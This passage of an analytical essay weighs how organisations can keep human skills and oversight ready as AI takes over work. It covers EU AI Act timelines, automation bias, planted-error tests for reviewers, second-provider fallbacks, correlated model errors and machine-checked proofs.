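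*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the articles in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. They will apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Since developers update AI systems often, the exemption may not last long.

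Under the same law, employers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support learning. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to recommend regular tests without AI.

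### Can people do the oversight that laws ask of them?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that people can oversee them reliably. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), he reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some told officials that they could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research contradicts all three approaches, because people do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors or biases. He also argued that such policies do harm by making a flawed system look safe and by letting its vendor and the officials who bought it shift blame to the people assigned to oversee it.

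Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that their planned oversight works. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and the same requirement would suit an organisation that claims its staff could take over from an AI.

Fink (2024) later applied the argument to Article 14, according to Margondai and colleagues. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Mitchell and colleagues build on, later argued that for oversight to succeed, overseers need to want to do the job well, be competent at it, and hold a post that rewards them for doing it well. Even a skilled reviewer would not meet these conditions if her bonus depended on the number of approvals.

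Experiments also suggest that a better arrangement can improve human oversight. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposing answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Kenton and colleagues found that these gains shrink or disappear when the judge has the same information as the models. Green's conclusion therefore holds best for the arrangement he studied, in which an official sees an algorithm's recommendation and decides whether to follow it. His evidence is about judging a working system's output, so it doesn't settle whether people could do the work themselves during an outage.

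### Ways to keep a skill in use

The most direct way to maintain skill is to do some of the work without AI. The evidence for this comes mainly from pilots, whose recent practice predicted precise flying better than their career experience did. But the Polish endoscopists did almost half of their examinations without AI and still found fewer adenomas in those examinations than they had before AI was introduced. If AI caused this decline, regular unaided work is not enough by itself, and someone also has to check how well people perform without AI.

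Unaided work becomes more expensive as AI gets faster. If AI makes a task k times as fast and people do a share s of cases without it, total working time rises by

extra time = s × (k − 1)

| AI speeds up the task by a factor of | Extra time if people do 10% of cases unaided | Extra time if people do 1% of cases unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 990% | 99% |

An employer whose AI doubles the speed of work can set aside one case in ten for staff to practise on without AI and still keep most of the time saved. At a hundredfold speed-up, setting aside even one case in a hundred nearly doubles the hours worked, although the total is still only about 2% of the hours before AI. Managers will therefore want to cut the share, so a fixed number of practice cases per person is easier to defend than a percentage.

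Another method is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's, because seeing the AI's answer first can sway them. When Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. The most experienced radiologists did best, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think first, for instance by delaying the AI's answer. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but disliked them more than designs that let them rely on the AI.

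Having people answer before they see the AI's answer saves no time, since they do the whole job, so it suits a sample of cases or the most dangerous ones. It also gives the employer a running record of what its people can do alone, which the Finnish accounting firm never had. If the share of correct first answers falls over two years on cases of similar difficulty, skill or effort is declining. The record may understate people's ability, because someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming may not try hard.

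Telling people about automation bias takes far fewer resources, but Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented it, even among experts. This raises doubts about Article 14, which relies partly on overseers "remaining aware" of the tendency.

Simulators work well for some skills. McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined earlier studies and found that medical trainees who practised deliberately on simulators learned specific clinical skills better than those with traditional training. For office work, a simulator can be as simple as a set of old cases with known outcomes, which staff work through without the AI. Choosing the cases is difficult because an AI is likely to fail when the work changes in a way nobody expected, and the old cases may not include a similar change.

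None of these methods helps much if only one person uses them. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and sharing the oversight of long-running work between shifts. The Finnish firm instead concentrated training on one "key user", who then left. But if an organisation has only enough practice cases for three people, dividing them among ten may leave all ten out of practice.

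A total headcount can also hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan report that ICLR, a large AI research conference, received 59.8 percent more papers in 2025 than in 2024 and more than doubled its list of reviewers. But it added only 31.9 percent more area chairs, the senior people who weigh conflicting reviews, so papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A company might likewise have plenty of people who can spot a fault but only one who can decide what to do about it.

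### Testing people with planted errors

The planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed as an incentive can also test reviewers, since real errors may be too rare to show whether reviewers would catch them. Airport security already tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same with an AI agent's output, and giving people who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training.

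A test with the AI switched on measures how far people defer to it. The employer has to repeat the test with the AI off to find out what people could do in an outage. Both versions must include some cases with nothing wrong, so that the employer can count false alarms.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's skill. If she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, or 75 percent, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. If she catches 75 of 100, the range is still about 65 to 83 percent. A few hundred cases spread across a team can therefore tell an employer a good deal about the team, but not much about each member.

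Planted errors can also make people look better at catching errors than they are. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test with many planted errors resembles the easier condition. It also measures only how well people catch the kinds of error its designers thought to plant.

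A software fault planted to test reviewers may reach customers if nobody removes it afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to rate staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without looking more carefully. Reviewers have more reason to accept the tests if a poor result leads to practice rather than a worse appraisal.

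### What a minimum standard costs

Gan and Gan's model of a team with an automated checker gives a rough estimate of the cost of keeping human skill in reserve. If the team must be able to catch at least half of all errors in any outage, the cost does not rise with the weakest or middle checker, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it rises by 0.106 from 0.701 per period, or about 15 percent.

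The new total of 0.807 is still a third below the 1.203 for an organisation with the middle checker. With these illustrative numbers, buying the best tool and maintaining a reserve costs less than using a worse tool that keeps people in practice.

Organisations that bear only 30 percent of the harm from errors have more reason to resist the standard. For them, meeting it with the best checker adds 0.190 per period, nearly twice as much, because most of the benefit goes to other people. A regulator probably could not rely on them to volunteer.

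Higher standards require far more skill. To catch 90 percent of errors unaided, a team would need 8.31 units of human capability, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases during an outage, instead of 5 percent, would cut the requirement by about half, to 4.26 units, but would delay more good work.

One advantage of setting a minimum over weighing costs and benefits is that nobody has to estimate how often outages will happen. A company that has used an AI service for three years without a long outage still knows very little about the chance of one.

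### The case for relying on machines

Someone could accept that skills fade and still think it wasteful to preserve them. On this view, AI already does much of the work better than people, and human reviewers make the results worse. If one AI fails, another can take over, and where a computer can prove that the work is correct, nobody needs to review it. Money spent on keeping people in practice would then do more good if spent on better machines.

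AI now clearly outperforms people on many tasks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023, experts with doctorates initially scored about 65 percent and the best version of GPT-4 scored 39 percent. By 2026 the leading model scored about 94 percent, according to the World Economic Forum article. Margondai and colleagues listed unfamiliar reasoning puzzles among the remaining human strengths because AI systems had scored under 5 percent on a test called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. People have since lost that advantage too, as ARC Prize, which runs the test, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent in November 2026.

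This is a strong reason to let AI do the work while it is running. During an outage, however, there may be no other machine to replace it, and a doctor who is worse than the AI is still much better than no doctor.

### When people make the results worse

The main evidence that human involvement can worsen results comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised by Margondai and colleagues. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people and AI worked on a task together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

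Combining people and AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations where the people were better than the AI, and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. A trial with doctors by Goh and colleagues (2024) fits this pattern: doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

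Most of the systems in the meta-analysis were older and simpler than today's, and results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict what will happen in any particular workplace. The broad finding is still a good argument against having a person approve every decision of an AI that is better at the task, but it is a weaker argument against keeping skilled people at all. Nobody in these experiments had to work without the AI after relying on it for years, and people did improve the results where their judgment was better than the AI's. When an employer lets its staff's skills fade, people who once improved the results start to make them worse.

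Margondai and colleagues conclude that people should set the task, handle exceptions and evaluate results, while organisations openly automate the rest. People in those roles would not practise the routine work, so an organisation that followed this advice would need to train its staff separately if it also expected them to take over the automated work.

### A second AI as the fallback

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services stopped or slowed badly for more than four hours. According to the company, new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that control its servers, and the overload also kept engineers from getting in to remove the software. Customers who also had an account with another AI company could have switched to its service.

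For short outages, a second provider is very good value, and few organisations could train a human reserve for the price of a second subscription. Suppose each of two services is down 0.5 percent of the time, about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime has a cause that affects both, they are down together for about four and a half hours a year. That is about 20 times as long, but still about a tenth of the downtime with one provider.

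But a single cause can disrupt several AI services at once. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT users might have overloaded the other two by switching to them as backups.

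A provider can also withdraw its service. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most direct access to its models from Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China. Using another supplier solves this problem unless the same dispute or government order affects that supplier too. An organisation can protect itself further by keeping a downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody outside can switch it off, though the model may be less capable than the best online service.

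A working backup may still repeat the first AI's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were test questions, not workplace decisions. An older experiment found a similar pattern in programs written by people. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version a million times. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The backup for the UK's air traffic system ran the same software as the main system, and both shut down on the same flight plan.

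When two AIs make similar mistakes, a less accurate person who makes different ones can be a more useful reviewer than the second AI. Suppose an AI misses one error in 100, and a second AI would miss half of those as well. Together they let one error in 200 through. A person who misses 30 percent of errors is far worse than either AI, but if her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, she and the first AI let only about one in 333 through. This works only if she examines the case herself, because if she defers to the AI's answer, she repeats all its mistakes.

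A second AI is therefore the better backup for short outages, and people are more valuable when the risk is that every available model would make the same mistake. People trained in the same place or from the same textbook also share mistakes, so an organisation can't assume that its human reviewers make mistakes independently.

### What proofs can replace

Machine-checked proofs can avoid this problem, because a simple program can verify each step without judgement. Writing them used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. The work was a joint project with the company Theorem.

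For the properties they cover, these proofs are better than any reviewer because they cover every case in their scope, including rare ones that a tired expert might miss. They also remain valid during an outage, as long as the code doesn't change. Gan and Gan's organisation would need less human skill if proofs ruled out whole classes of error before a reviewer saw the change.

But people still have to decide what to prove about a program. A sorting program should return items in order, yet a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement. The full requirement is that the output contains exactly the same items as the input, in order. Someone who understands the program's purpose has to notice what the first requirement leaves out, and the purpose of software for a tax system or a hospital is much harder to state.

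The scope of a proof also matters. One of Anthropic's results shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do one thing at a time. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, all outside the part that the proofs covered. The bugs came from incomplete requirements, the verification tools, and ordinary code around the verified part that did not behave as the proofs assumed.

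Proofs thus reduce the number of people who need to read code line by line, but some people must still understand what the code is for. Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what outcome one wants from being able to verify a result, and they see no obvious reason why handing work to AI should weaken the ability to know what one wants. But in some jobs, people know what to want only because they have done the work. For example, an accountant who never learned that a tax adjustment existed could not ask for it.

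Reviewers' judgements may also shape future AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies train systems partly on what users approve, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries whose errors are harder to catch. They infer this from how training works and have not measured it. Their argument suggests that even an organisation that relies mostly on machines should have some people who check outputs carefully before approving them.

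Outside software, proofs are much less help. Nobody can prove that an endoscopist has found every adenoma.

### When to pause and when to keep people ready

Many services can stop for a while. If a company's code-checking AI fails, most software changes can wait a day, and waiting lets through fewer errors than asking people who are out of practice to review them. Gan and Gan note that where an organisation can safely delay decisions, it may need only a small reserve, or none. Pausing a service also takes less skill than keeping it running, though somebody still has to notice that the AI has gone wrong. It helps to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before people stop using it, as the nine cybersecurity agencies advise for industrial systems.

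An organisation can pause most of its work in an emergency, so it can keep people in practice for only the part that can't wait. Suppose a company reviews 200 software changes a day, of which ten are urgent, and a practised person can review five a day unaided. Reviewing everything by hand would take 40 people, but reviewing the urgent changes would take only two. If the company keeps four people in practice, and can reach each of them in an emergency with probability 0.8, it will reach at least two of them 97 percent of the time.

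Pausing does not work when stopping is dangerous. An airliner cannot safely stop in mid-air, and a hospital cannot suspend intensive care while it waits for a supplier. In such work, people have to be ready before the failure. The table applies this test to several kinds of work.

| Work | Can it stop if the AI or other automation fails? | Sensible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | Not until it has landed | Two pilots in practice |
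| Restoring a power grid | No, since every hour without power does harm | Crews who rehearse on simulators |
| Colonoscopy | Yes, but delay can harm patients | Doctors continue without AI |
| Air traffic control | Partly, by accepting fewer flights | Enough staff for reduced traffic |
| Reviewing software changes | Usually, apart from urgent repairs | Pause, with a few reviewers on call |
| Yearly tax calculations | Until the filing deadline | Pause, with someone who can teach the method |

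Colonoscopy is the easiest case, since a doctor has to perform the examination anyway and the AI only helps with part of it. Even if unaided detection has fallen as much as it did in Poland, doctors would still find more by examining patients without the AI than by cancelling the examination.

Air traffic control shows how to compare the costs. The manual fallback that NATS considered would have cost £10.75 million a year. The 2023 failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers, though cutting traffic for a day was safe. If such a failure happened once a decade, the fallback would cost about £150 per affected passenger, even if it prevented all of the disruption, which it would not have done. If one happened every year, the figure would be about £15, and the manual staff would look like good value.

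The length of the failure matters too. A pause that does little harm for a day may be ruinous after a month, and if a supplier withdraws its product for good, as happened to the Finnish accountants, waiting will not help. The accountants needed at least one person who still understood the calculation and could have taught the others, but they did not need a full manual team on standby while the program worked. For work that can wait a few weeks, paying two or three such people to stay in practice is probably the best use of a small budget.
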